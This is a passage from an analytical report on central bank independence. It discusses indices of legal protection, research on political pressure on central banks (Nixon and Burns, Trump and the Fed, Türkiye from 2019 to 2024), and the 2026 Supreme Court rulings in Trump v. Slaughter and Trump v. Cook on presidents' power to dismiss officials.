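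The right way to weight the provisions is unclear. In a survey described in the IMF's *Central Bank Independence* (2024), central bankers rated financial independence as the most critical and a ban on short-term lending to the government as less important. An index that takes a simple average of the provisions gives both the same weight.

Governments have often changed central bank laws. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (2020) counts 266 reforms between 1985 and 2012, 236 of them in developing countries. Some governments have since reduced their central banks' legal independence. *Populism and central bank independence*, published by SUERF, a European network of central bankers and economists, finds that legal independence tends to fall as a country's politics become more populist. But a bank's independence score can also fall without politicians gaining control.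 SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* notes that some recent reversals came from giving banks secondary goals, such as financial stability or climate change.

### Whether the law lowers inflation

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that, among sixteen rich countries, those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, without weaker growth. This correlation did much to make independence popular. As Nagel explains, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found the same pattern in advanced economies but not in developing ones, where inflation was higher if governments replaced the governor more often, and the bank's legal independence didn't predict it. The link with turnover is ambiguous, because high inflation can also lead governments to replace the governor.

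Nagel, who has an interest in the answer, concludes that independence does lower inflation, although studies that deal carefully with cause and effect often find a smaller effect. The studies he cites disagree more than his conclusion suggests. One covered more than a hundred countries and found a significant effect in only a minority of them. Another found the effect only in developing economies, and a third only in advanced ones. Given these conflicting results, whether a law granting independence lowers inflation probably depends on something other than the law itself.

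One candidate is how governments choose central bank governors. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, classified 132 changes of governor in 28 economies from 2000 to 2024. Long-term inflation expectations stayed close to the bank's target in economies where none of the changes were politically motivated, but exceeded it by more than 2 percentage points where nearly all of them were. Romelli's legal index showed no such relationship with expectations.

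### Posen's argument about the financial sector

Adam Posen, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that central bank independence laws and low inflation have a common cause. Banks and other financial firms lose from inflation. Where they are united and have political influence, they help to establish an independent central bank and then defend it when fighting inflation raises unemployment. Without such a group's support, passing the same law changes very little. Posen also quotes the economist Bennett McCallum, who made the related point that a government unable to bind itself to low inflation cannot bind itself to leaving the central bank alone either, so delegating the task only moves the problem.

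Carpenter's theory of outside allies can be applied to central banks. Financial firms cannot bargain directly with the government over the price level, so they need the central bank's expertise and legitimacy, and the bank needs their protection. In Carpenter's terms, the bank has something like uniqueness but little multiplicity, because its main defenders share a single interest.

Posen could not observe lobbying in dozens of countries, so he built an index from four conditions that should make financial firms more united or more influential:

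- *Universal banking* (1 or 0). If banks can also deal in securities or insurance, the sector has fewer internal rivalries.
- *Separate supervision* (1, 0.5 or 0). If the central bank also supervises banks, they may spend their effort fighting its rules instead of defending it.
- *Federalism* (1 or 0). Federal systems give more openings to groups that can present a united front across regions.
- *Party fragmentation* (subtracted). This is the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties. With fewer parties, a national lobby can more easily reach the people who decide.

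A federal country with universal banking, a separate supervisor and a fragmentation of 0.6 would score 2.4 out of a possible 3.

Posen compared averages for each decade from 1950 to 1989 in seventeen rich countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with legal independence 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 and annual inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. In a regression that included both measures, the index still predicted inflation but legal independence did not. The results for a wider group of 32 countries were in the same direction but weaker.

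No part of the index measures what bankers wanted or did. In the rich countries, separate supervision and federalism predicted lower inflation, but universal banking did not. Federalism might also restrain inflation for reasons unrelated to bankers. The 68 observations come from only seventeen countries, whose institutions changed slowly, so the standard errors understate the uncertainty. At least one score looks wrong. Belgium's 2.81 for the 1980s, the highest in the data, implies only a 19 percent chance that two randomly chosen legislators came from different parties, although about a dozen parties sat in its parliament.

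Brazil would have scored well above average, but it had repeated hyperinflation. Posen left it out of the regressions, reasoning that a financial sector exposed to extreme inflation for long enough adapts and begins to profit from it. Brazilian banks had invested in automation and branches suited to fast-changing prices, and earned a great deal from lending to the government and managing customers' idle balances. Their profits dropped when Brazil introduced a new currency in the 1990s. This explanation is plausible, but unless researchers measure the banks' interests beforehand, it lets the theory explain high inflation as well as low. It also suggests that a captured leader could weaken a central bank without attacking it, by enriching the bank's allies through the new policy.

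### Records of political pressure

Posen's conditions change over decades, but a leader can start pressing a central bank much more quickly. Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, measured this pressure by searching two firms' regular country reports for signs of interference with 118 central banks from 2010 to 2019. About 39 percent of the banks came under pressure at least once. The share under pressure averaged 6 percent per quarter and reached 14 percent in early 2019. Nationalist governments were especially likely to press their banks. Binder's summary of the research, *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, reports that over 90 percent of the pressure was for easier monetary policy.

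Central banks with stronger legal independence did not face less political pressure, except in poorer countries, where they faced slightly less. Inflation was predicted by political pressure but not by legal independence. Prices tended to rise faster after a bank was pressured, even when it reportedly resisted, perhaps because people began to doubt that it would keep resisting.

The lack of a link between legal independence and political pressure in Binder's data is weaker evidence against independence laws than it seems. A government that can simply instruct its central bank doesn't need to complain about it, so an analyst might record no pressure. A strong law may turn private instructions into public quarrels, which would be useful against a captured leader but would make the law look less effective in Binder's data.

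In Argentina, political pressure on the central bank came before legal change. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner began using the bank's reserves to pay for government spending in 2010, and the governor, Martín Redrado, resigned. His successor was more compliant, and in 2012 a new charter gave the bank broader goals and let the government borrow reserves that the board judged to be excess. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, which uses more than 9,000 analysts' reports, finds that populist politicians press central banks more often than other politicians do, unless financial markets restrain them, and more often get the interest rate cuts they want. Its model predicts that populists will often get these cuts without changing the bank's legal status.

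### What presidents asked of the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has had roughly the same legal structure since the 1930s, so the law can't explain much of the difference in how presidents have treated it. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, went through presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of these contacts, while Bill Clinton had 6 in eight years.

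Nixon believed that tight money had lost him the 1960 election, and he did not want that to happen again in 1972. In each of the last two quarters of 1971 he had 17 contacts with the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, a friend he had appointed. In February 1972 Nixon said on tape, "War is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some." Interest rates fell before the election by more than economic conditions seemed to justify. Burns's colleagues on the rate-setting committee cast 22 dissenting votes before the election, 20 of them for tighter policy. After the election, 12 of 17 dissenting votes were for easier policy.

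Drechsel used this episode to estimate how political pressure affects the economy. In the statistical model, a pressure shock is an event that raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and that explains most of the jump in contacts in late 1971. Ten extra contacts in a quarter lower interest rates by about 1 percentage point and leave prices about 4 percent higher after several years. Scaled in proportion, 17 contacts, half of Nixon's 34 over six months, would leave prices about 7 percent higher. There was no clear gain in output or employment, which is what Barro and Gordon's model predicts if people recognize the attempt to stimulate the economy.

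The estimates are imprecise. The range that should contain the true effect on prices 68 percent of the time excludes zero only at some horizons, and the range for output is so wide that a real gain is possible. The definition of the shock also requires prices to rise during the first six months. Handlan, in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides on the paper, points to the many other inflationary shocks of the 1970s. Drechsel partly answers this objection by estimating, without the data on contacts, that an unspecified inflationary shock in 1971 raises prices only briefly.

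The design has a more basic limit for studying captured leaders, because it counts pressure only when interest rates fell. It estimates what happens when a central bank gives in, but not how likely that is. The likelihood seems to depend heavily on who is in charge. Under much the same law, Burns eased policy before an election, while Paul Volcker raised rates steeply from 1979 and kept them high through a deep recession.

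A leader who can choose the central bank's governor can influence policy without having to persuade the incumbent. Bolhuis and colleagues judged 50 of the 132 changes of governor they studied to be politically motivated. These made up 48 percent of the changes in emerging markets but 13 percent in advanced economies. After the announcement of such a change, short-term interest rates fell while inflation and growth rose. Long-term inflation expectations rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point over two years, but only if the new governor held unorthodox views.

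The gain in growth differs from Drechsel's result but fits the second row of the inflation table, where a surprise temporarily raises output. The finding about unorthodox governors may partly reflect hindsight, because the classification used news from a governor's whole term. A governor whose cuts had led to high inflation was probably easier to label unorthodox.

### How investors react to attacks on the Fed

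The prices of contracts tied to future interest rates show within minutes what traders expect the Fed to do. *Threats to central bank independence* (Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues, 2023) compared these prices just before and after tweets in which President Trump criticized the Fed. Expected interest rates fell, especially at longer horizons. An earlier version, Bianchi (2019), put the average cumulative fall at about 0.10 percentage points and the largest at 0.185. Stock prices rose and long-term government borrowing became cheaper. A president who wanted easy money would welcome these effects, so in the terms of the earlier model, investors' reactions made C smaller.

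In data covering a longer period, markets react little to any single remark. Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Quantifying Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used language models to find politicians' comments on the Fed in Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025. Each call for lower rates reduced near-term rate expectations by about 0.01 percentage points, equivalent to a 4-percentage-point increase in the chance of a standard quarter-point cut. Presidents' comments had a detectable effect, but those by Treasury secretaries and members of Congress did not. The effect was smaller during Trump's presidencies than at other times. The dollar fell slightly, but investors' inflation expectations did not move.

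Investors reacted differently after Trump returned to office in 2025. Nagel describes research by Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, two economists at Germany's central bank, on Trump's posts and on press reports about pressure on the Fed. Government bond yields still fell, but stock prices fell too, volatility increased, gold rose and the dollar weakened markedly. Inflation expectations, if anything, declined slightly. Frankovic and Karau think investors were worried about American institutions in general and moving their money elsewhere.

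The best-known episode came in April 2025, when Trump talked of dismissing the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell. A Bloomberg index of the dollar fell by as much as 1 percent in a day, to its lowest level since late 2023, according to a news report reposted in Monex USA's *In the News*. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. The sequence suggests that the market reaction deterred him, but new tariffs were also unsettling markets. Outlook Business' *Trump’s Threats to Powell Puts Dollar’s Safe Haven Tag Under Test* attributed the dollar's fall to both the threats and the tariffs.

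Investors stayed calm about inflation, probably because they trusted the Fed to keep prices stable despite the pressure. But if a central bank's good reputation keeps long-term interest rates low while a president attacks it, the attack does the president less harm. The reputation may therefore delay the market reaction that would have protected the bank.

Choosing a new chair has not clearly given Trump the policy he wanted. Kevin Warsh, his pick to succeed Powell, took office in May 2026. By July Warsh was promising to stay independent and bring inflation down, which made the interest rate cuts Trump had sought unlikely, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026). A month later, Vogel (2026) reported in *Wird Kevin Warsh zur "Sockenpuppe" von Donald Trump?* that Warsh had apparently talked to Trump repeatedly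 in secret. Trump has also renewed his attempt to remove Fed governor Lisa Cook, so Warsh has to defend the Fed against the president who chose him, as Raw Story's *Trump forces hand-picked Fed chief into brawl* (2026) notes.

Secret contacts matter because investors can react only to what they see. In Drechsel's analysis, if pressure stayed entirely hidden, the resulting policy easing would look like an ordinary decision. An adviser who wanted to steer the Fed through a captured president would therefore do better to avoid public posts like those economists have studied.

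### Türkiye, 2019 to 2024

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has long held that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists believe. The central bank had strong legal protection. Binder reports that its law scored 0.9 out of 1 in data that end in 2012, higher than about 90 percent of central banks, although the bank came under pressure in 60 percent of quarters. In July 2018 Türkiye moved to a presidential system, and Erdoğan gained the power to appoint and dismiss the governor by decree, which he used within a year.

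| Date | Event | Policy rate | Annual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Erdoğan dismisses Murat Çetinkaya, who had not cut rates | 24% | 16.7% |
| November 2020 | Erdoğan dismisses Murat Uysal after the lira falls | 10.25% | 14.0% |
| March 2021 | Erdoğan dismisses Naci Ağbal two days after a rate increase | 19% | 16.2% |
| December 2021 | Şahap Kavcıoğlu makes a fourth cut in a row | 14% | 36.1% |
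| October 2022 | Kavcıoğlu keeps cutting | 10.5% | 85.5% |
| June 2023 | Hafize Gaye Erkan takes over and begins raising rates | 15% | 38.2% |
| March 2024 | Fatih Karahan makes the last increase | 50% | 68.5% |

Uysal cut the interest rate by 4.25 percentage points only nineteen days after Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya. But a new governor didn't always do what Erdoğan wanted. Ağbal, a former finance minister whom Erdoğan had appointed, raised the rate from 10.25 to 19 percent in about four months. When Erdoğan dismissed him, the lira lost more than a tenth of its value at one point on the next trading day. His successor, Kavcıoğlu, had publicly criticized high rates but waited six months before cutting them. In October 2021 Erdoğan dismissed three members of the rate-setting committee, and larger cuts followed.

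The lira fell from about 8 to the dollar in early September 2021 to more than 18 at its weakest that December. Erdoğan kept to his policy, and his government promised to compensate savers for currency losses if they kept their money in lira. This slowed the move out of lira at great public expense. By May 2023, when he won reelection, the central bank's net foreign reserves had fallen below zero. He then brought in Mehmet Şimşek, a finance minister whom foreign investors knew and trusted, and Erkan, a former American bank executive. The central bank raised its interest rate from 8.5 to 45 percent in eight months. Erkan resigned in February 2024 after a newspaper reported that her father had interfered in the bank's work, which the bank denied. Her deputy, Karahan, continued the policy. Inflation peaked again at about 75 percent in May 2024 and was near 31 percent at the end of 2025.

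Expertise did not protect Turkey's central bank, because Erdoğan distrusted its economists' view of interest rates, much as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. distrusted the FDA's staff. Cutting an interest rate also takes far less skill than redirecting tax audits, and a captured central bank head would need only a majority of a small committee to do it.

Creditors did not prevent any of the dismissals, but they probably forced the reversal of the rate cuts, since Türkiye relied on foreign money to pay for its imports and was running out of it. The reversal came 21 months after the first cut in September 2021. Its timing also fits a simpler explanation, that Erdoğan wanted cheap credit before an election and no longer needed it afterwards. He let the bank raise rates in 2023, but the law scarcely changed, and he could have withdrawn that freedom by decree at any time.

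### Law, reputation or creditors

Creditors probably do the most to protect central banks, but only where the government needs to borrow from people who can take their money elsewhere. This would explain why populists hold back when markets constrain them, and why similar laws have different effects in different countries. It also fits Posen's view that a statute needs defenders, although his index measures them only indirectly. A large country that borrows in its own currency has more room to ignore creditors than Türkiye did.

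Legal protection does more to slow a governor's dismissal than to prevent it. When a president needs a legal reason to dismiss a governor, the attempt takes time and is public, so investors can react and the bank's other allies can protest. Türkiye removed that requirement in 2018 and had a new governor a year later. Central Banking's *Legal independence ‘not 100% insurance’, warns Posen* reports Posen's later view that "every central bank takes into account its political environment," including the European Central Bank, which may have the strongest legal protection.

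Reputation is the hardest of the three to isolate. Officials at a central bank with a long record of low inflation know that the bank has more to lose by giving in to political pressure. But most voters follow monetary policy much less closely than food safety or the mail, and none of these studies shows the general public stopping an attack on a central bank. The reputation that protects central banks is mainly their reputation among investors, which is hard to separate in practice from the power of creditors.

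Creditors can restrain a captured leader without discovering the capture, because they sell the currency within minutes when they expect to lose money. But a hostile government steering the leader might welcome a weaker currency, and anyone who knew beforehand of the leader's attack on the central bank could profit by betting on the fall. Creditors also have little reason to object if a leader redirects the central bank in ways that don't threaten their money. Many central banks supervise private banks, run payment systems and lend to foreign central banks in a crisis. A leader could use those powers to shield a friendly bank, cut off an opponent's payments or refuse help to an ally, and bond prices might hardly move.

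## Legal evidence on terms, dismissal and the 2026 Supreme Court rulings

Legal protection against dismissal can slow a president by years, but since June 2026 the Federal Reserve is the only major federal regulator that clearly still has it. On June 29 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, and the same reasoning probably applies to dozens of similar commissions. In a second ruling that day, the Court let Fed governor Lisa Cook keep her post while she contests her dismissal. Her case is the best recent evidence of how long such protection can delay a removal.

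### How staggered terms delay a majority

The Fed's Board of Governors has seven members with fourteen-year terms. Congress staggered the terms so that one ends every two years, on January 31 of an even-numbered year. Presidents take office in January of an odd-numbered year, so two seats come free in a four-year presidential term, one after about a year and the other after about three. A majority takes four seats, and the fourth comes free about seven years after the first inauguration, when a reelected president has about a year left. The Senate can delay a president's majority further by refusing to confirm anyone, because a governor whose term has ended stays until a successor takes over.

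In practice, governors often leave early. Cook joined the board in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term. The table shows how much early departures matter, assuming that a president starts with no allies on the board, governors leave independently of each other, and the Senate confirms every replacement immediately.

| Chance that a governor leaves early in a given year | Chance of a majority within two years | Chance of a majority within four years |
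|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1% | 23% |
| 10% | 9% | 56% |
| 20% | 37% | 91% |

With a 10 percent departure rate, the president probably gets a majority on the board before the term ends but has little chance of one in the first two years. Long terms therefore protect the board mainly against a sudden takeover. They also give a leader a reason to make the job unpleasant so that governors leave, since doubling the departure rate from 10 to 20 percent roughly quadruples the chance of a majority within two years.

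Most presidents start with some allies on the Federal Reserve Board. In August 2025, two governors were Trump's appointees from his first term, and a resignation had just opened a third seat. Filling Cook's seat would have given him a fourth appointee.

Four governors are a majority of the board but not of the rate-setting committee, which has twelve votes. Five of those votes belong to presidents of the regional reserve banks, and each bank's directors choose its president with the board's approval. A U.S. president who relied only on governors would need all seven, and the seventh seat comes free thirteen years after the inauguration. The Federal Reserve Act allows the board to remove officers of the reserve banks, so four governors could try to change the other votes. *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*, in the political science newsletter Good Authority, adds that the justices left open whether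 a U.S. president could dismiss the reserve bank presidents directly.

The FTC shows how much faster a president can change a commission by dismissing members than by waiting for their terms to expire. Its five members serve seven-year terms, so about three seats, a majority, would normally expire in four years. When Trump took office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day, and the previous chair, a Democrat, resigned a few weeks later. In March he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, so the commission had no Democrats about two months after he took office. Under the new rule, a president could remove all opposing members in a single day.

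### Why the Court let presidents dismiss commissioners

Since 1914 the law had allowed presidents to dismiss FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Franklin Roosevelt ignored this rule when he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative Republican, because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. Humphrey sued but died before the Court decided the case, which is why it is called *Humphrey's Executor*. In 1935 the justices unanimously ruled for his estate. They reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so the president did not need full control over it. Congress later created many more commissions with similar protection.

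Trump told Slaughter that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse her of any of the listed faults. The lower courts followed the 1935 precedent and ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case, so the legal protection kept her in office for very little of the fifteen months between her dismissal and the final ruling.

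In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president, who has to rely on subordinates to exercise it. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that a president can answer for what they do only if he can remove them. He said that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789, and that the Court had confirmed it in 1926 when it let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them. Roberts considered all of this executive power, so he concluded that the commissioners' protection from dismissal was unconstitutional.

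Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removing such officials, and that Congress had built dozens of agencies in reliance on the 1935 ruling. Presidents already influenced the commissions by choosing their chairs and shaping their budgets. She also thought the loss of for-cause protection would greatly weaken other safeguards. A rule that reserves seats for both parties offers little protection if the president can dismiss everyone from the other party, and enough dismissals could leave a commission with only its chair.

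The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections elsewhere are now "on precarious legal footing." The ruling may also affect commissions whose members never had statutory protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that no statute protected members of the Securities and Exchange Commission from dismissal, although in practice they had generally been as independent as commissioners with such protection.

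Gorsuch voted with the majority but described how a president could now use several agencies against one company. In his example, a company that the White House dislikes might survive an investigation by the communications regulator and then face an FTC rule against one of its business practices, a case before the workplace safety regulator, and prosecution for a crime that the securities regulator had just defined. A captured leader could coordinate agencies against an opponent in the same way.

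Congress could take some of these powers back, but Gorsuch expected presidents to veto any such bill. Congress may then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto and recover a power it gave away by a simple majority. Gorsuch wanted the courts to narrow the agencies' powers instead. That would give a captured leader less power to redirect, but it would also limit an honest regulator.

Congress also has options that don't limit dismissal, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission can act. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to act and the president's party may hold only three seats. A president could dismiss the other two members immediately, but the commission then couldn't act until the Senate confirmed a replacement from outside the president's party. Such a rule would considerably slow a president's efforts to redirect the commission,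 but it wouldn't slow efforts to shut it down.

### Why the Fed is an exception

Cook's dispute began on August 20, 2025, when William Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loans. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour. Five days later he announced that he had dismissed her for cause. Cook sued, and on September 9 a district judge ordered that she stay in office for the time being.

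In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices left that order in place and rejected each of the administration's main arguments:

- *Courts can't review a president's judgment that there was cause.* Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, answered that only a president may decide to remove a governor, but not for any reason or none.
- *"Cause" includes any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence.* Roberts required a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the job. Courts should ask whether the charge really shows unfitness, or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement.
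- *A court may award back pay later but may not keep a governor in office during the lawsuit.* Roberts found that courts had long protected officeholders while a dispute over their title continued.

Cook had argued that only misconduct in office or ineligibility could count as cause, but Roberts thought that too strict. The Court decided the case on the narrower ground that Trump had given her no proper notice of the evidence and no chance to respond. She was entitled to both, though not to a trial or a meeting with the president, and an exchange of documents might be enough.

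The Court also held that the governors' protection is constitutional. Roberts traced it to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose most of the banks' directors, and presidents appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the First Bank, had feared that even a suspicion of political control would ruin its credit.

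The ruling on whether an official stays in office during the lawsuit probably matters most for delay, because even a strong legal claim does little to slow a leader if the official is out of office until the verdict. Slaughter and Cook both had for-cause protection and both won in the lower courts, but only Cook kept working. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) lists other cases with mixed results. The Supreme Court kept dismissed members of the labor relations and civil service boards out of office during their lawsuits, but let the Register of Copyrights stay.

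### Whether the two rulings conflict

Under *Slaughter*, an agency that enforces federal law against private parties exercises the president's power. The Fed does this when it supervises banks, and Sotomayor noted that it can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. Two other agencies also supervise banks but do not have the Fed's exception. The historical comparison is also inexact, because the early banks were mostly private companies, while presidents appoint all seven Fed governors.

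Roberts answered that the resemblance does not have to be exact. In his view, the important thing is the principle that politics should not interfere with monetary policy, and Congress may apply that principle to a more complicated economy. Sotomayor accepted much of this but asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook*. She saw "serious tension" between the two decisions and objected that the Court had settled the Fed's constitutional status in a few paragraphs when neither side had asked it to.

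Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* says it is hard not to conclude that the majority made a policy judgment about the dangers of political control over interest rates. That seems right, and the judgment may well be sound, but the reasons for it would also apply to other agencies whose decisions need to be predictable, such as those that regulate nuclear power.

The conflict matters for how long the exception will last. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities. The other three votes for Cook came from the *Slaughter* dissenters, and Brookings expects them to keep supporting any exception to that ruling. If one of these five justices left the Court, the exception might depend on Barrett, Gorsuch and Justice Samuel Alito. They objected to deciding the question in this case but did not say that the Fed's protection was unconstitutional. Only Justice Clarence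 Thomas was willing to strike it down.

The exception also covers more than interest rates. In a footnote to his opinion, Roberts upheld the Fed with its existing enforcement powers, which reportedly include much of the bank supervision that creditors have little reason to defend. But he warned that Congress might not be able to protect new powers "attenuated from monetary policy," so giving the Fed more regulatory work could weaken its legal position.

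### Cook's case since the ruling

A few days after the decision, Trump suggested that he might keep trying to remove Cook, according to Brookings. He could try again because presidents may still dismiss governors if they establish cause more carefully than he did with Cook, as Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) explained.

The next attempt began on October 9, when Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" and said that Cook "shall" answer its questions at the White House on November 5, in a closed hearing with a published transcript. Rugaber (2026) notes in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* that the Fed had raised interest rates the month before, under the chair Trump had chosen, and that Trump and some of his advisers blamed the wider rate-setting committee for the increase. Cook's lawyers called her mortgage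 statement an inadvertent error and said she had described the property as a vacation home in other documents.

Lisa Cook's lawyers called the inquiry "demonstrably biased" but at first left open whether she would attend the White House hearing (PBS News, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). By November 17, the hearing had moved to December and Cook had declined to appear (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). Her lawyer said she had "no legal obligation" to attend and would not take part unless the process changed (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*).

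Refusing carries some risk, because the Court required only a chance to respond, and the administration can argue that Cook had one and turned it down. She can argue that the committee had already made up its mind, and that this is evidence that the charge is a pretext. Brookings thinks it quite possible that a judge would again keep her in office during the litigation, because judges also weigh the public interest and the Supreme Court has stressed the importance of the Fed's independence.

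When Cook declined to attend, almost fifteen months had passed since Trump announced her dismissal, and she was still in office. A future president would probably lose less time, because ten of those months were spent on litigation over a dismissal that had skipped the required steps, and the White House then waited more than three months before starting again. A president who followed the ruling from the start could probably send the charges, receive a written answer and announce a decision within weeks. After that, the delay would depend almost entirely on whether a judge blocked the dismissal.

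A single senator may have stopped another form of pressure on the Fed. In late 2025 the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over statements to Congress about a building renovation. Brookings notes that the department dropped it in April 2026, reportedly because at least one Republican on the Senate Banking Committee would not advance Kevin Warsh's nomination to succeed Powell until it did. The Senate had leverage because Trump needed its consent to appoint Warsh. It would have less leverage over a captured leader who is content with acting officials.

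### Career staff and the courts

Control over commissioners matters less if the staff below them can refuse improper orders without losing their jobs. Civil service law protects most career officials from arbitrary dismissal, but it exempts posts that involve making or advocating policy. In June 2026 Trump used that exemption to move about 8,000 career posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, whose holders serve at will. The rule behind the category could eventually cover tens of thousands of posts, in commissions as well as departments.

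Presidents already fill about 4,000 political posts, so the order's 8,000 roughly triple the number of policy posts whose holders they can easily dismiss, though they make up only about 0.4 percent of the federal workforce. Weber thought that an occupier needed to change only the top officials, and the order covers the posts just below them. Supporters argue that elected leaders can't carry out their program if senior staff obstruct it. A captured leader would probably benefit mainly from the threat of dismissal, because officials who obey out of fear can still use their expertise for the leader.

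*Slaughter* may eventually weaken other career staff's protection from dismissal. An 1886 precedent allows Congress to protect lower-ranking officers appointed by department heads from dismissal, and the majority did not overrule it. But Roberts described a chain of command that reaches "the lowest officers," and Sotomayor noted that the government had admitted its logic covers these officers and perhaps career civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

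For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, partly because the agency knew the subject better than they did. The Supreme Court had already ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

The change makes expertise less useful to an agency in court, but it also restrains a leader who tells an agency to find new powers in an old law. Roberts quoted *Loper Bright* in *Cook* when he rejected the claim that a president alone decides what counts as cause. The safeguard is limited because someone has to sue and wait for a ruling, and because judges still largely defer to an agency's findings of fact. A captured leader might therefore achieve more by making staff slant the evidence than by stretching the law.

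### How far a president's legal reach extends

The table starts with the bodies that a US president can change most easily. A US president has no power over the European Central Bank (ECB), so its row shows what one member government can do instead.

| Body | Legal power over its leaders | Main legal sources of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Executive departments | Dismissal at will | Senate confirmation, rules for making regulations, protection for most career staff |
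| Former independent commissions | Probably dismissal at will since June 2026 | The same, plus any quorum rule |
| Federal Reserve | Dismissal for cause after notice and a chance to respond | Court review, staggered terms, the reserve banks' five votes |
| Legislative-branch offices | Limited, and disputed for some offices | Lawsuits, Congress's own control |
| State governments | None | The president must bargain, sue or withhold money |
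| ECB | One government appoints one national governor | An EU treaty that all member states would have to amend |

The legislative-branch offices could help most by detecting capture. They include the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies and whose head only Congress can remove. *Slaughter* should not threaten this arrangement, since Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work. But these offices mostly investigate and report, so they can tell Congress that an agency is behaving strangely but cannot order it to stop.

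The boundary is unclear. The Register of Copyrights, for example, works within the Library of Congress but also administers federal copyright law. The Supreme Court let Shira Perlmutter stay in that post during her lawsuit but did not settle whether Trump could dismiss her.

State governments are much harder for a president to redirect, because voters or governors choose their officials and the president can't dismiss them. The Supreme Court has long held that the federal government may not order state officials to carry out a federal program. States, cities and counties run elections and employ most of the country's police officers. A president can still pressure them through federal grants and prosecutions, and states whose leaders support the president may cooperate without it.

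The ECB has the strongest legal protection in the table. Its six executive board members serve single eight-year terms and set interest rates together with the central bank governors of the 21 euro countries. The treaty bars them all from taking instructions from governments. A dismissed national governor can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2019 annulled Latvia's suspension of its governor, about a year after Latvia imposed it. A captured leader of one euro country would have to wait for a vacancy and would then gain one seat out of 27. The same protection also constrains honest governments, since voters in one country can't change the bank's mandate, however large their majority.

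### The democratic objection

A law that stops a captured leader from redirecting an agency also stops a leader whom voters elected to change it. Roberts thought that insulation prevents voters from holding anyone responsible. When one president is in charge, he wrote, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." He also argued that commissions free of the president tend to obey Congress instead, which agrees with Carpenter's account of the early FTC. Insulation also doesn't guarantee expertise. According to Gorsuch, Humphrey was a former congressman who owed his FTC seat mainly to party loyalty and had close ties to lumber companies that the agency had investigated.

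Agencies that protect themselves through reputation raise a similar problem. Anthony Bertelli and Madalina Busuioc argue in *Reputation-Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* (2021) that a strong reputation can give an agency authority that nobody delegated to it and that politicians are reluctant to check. Comstock's long career at the Post Office fits this argument well.

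Sotomayor replied that insulating agencies from the president is a democratic choice. Elected Congresses created the commissions, and more than a dozen presidents worked with them. Voters may reasonably want a regulator whose decisions don't depend on who won the last election, and Roberts accepted this for interest rates. Yet a protection is less clearly democratic when the voters who chose it died decades ago and a president's veto makes it hard for today's voters to repeal. The same problem applies to the powers that *Slaughter* moved to the president.

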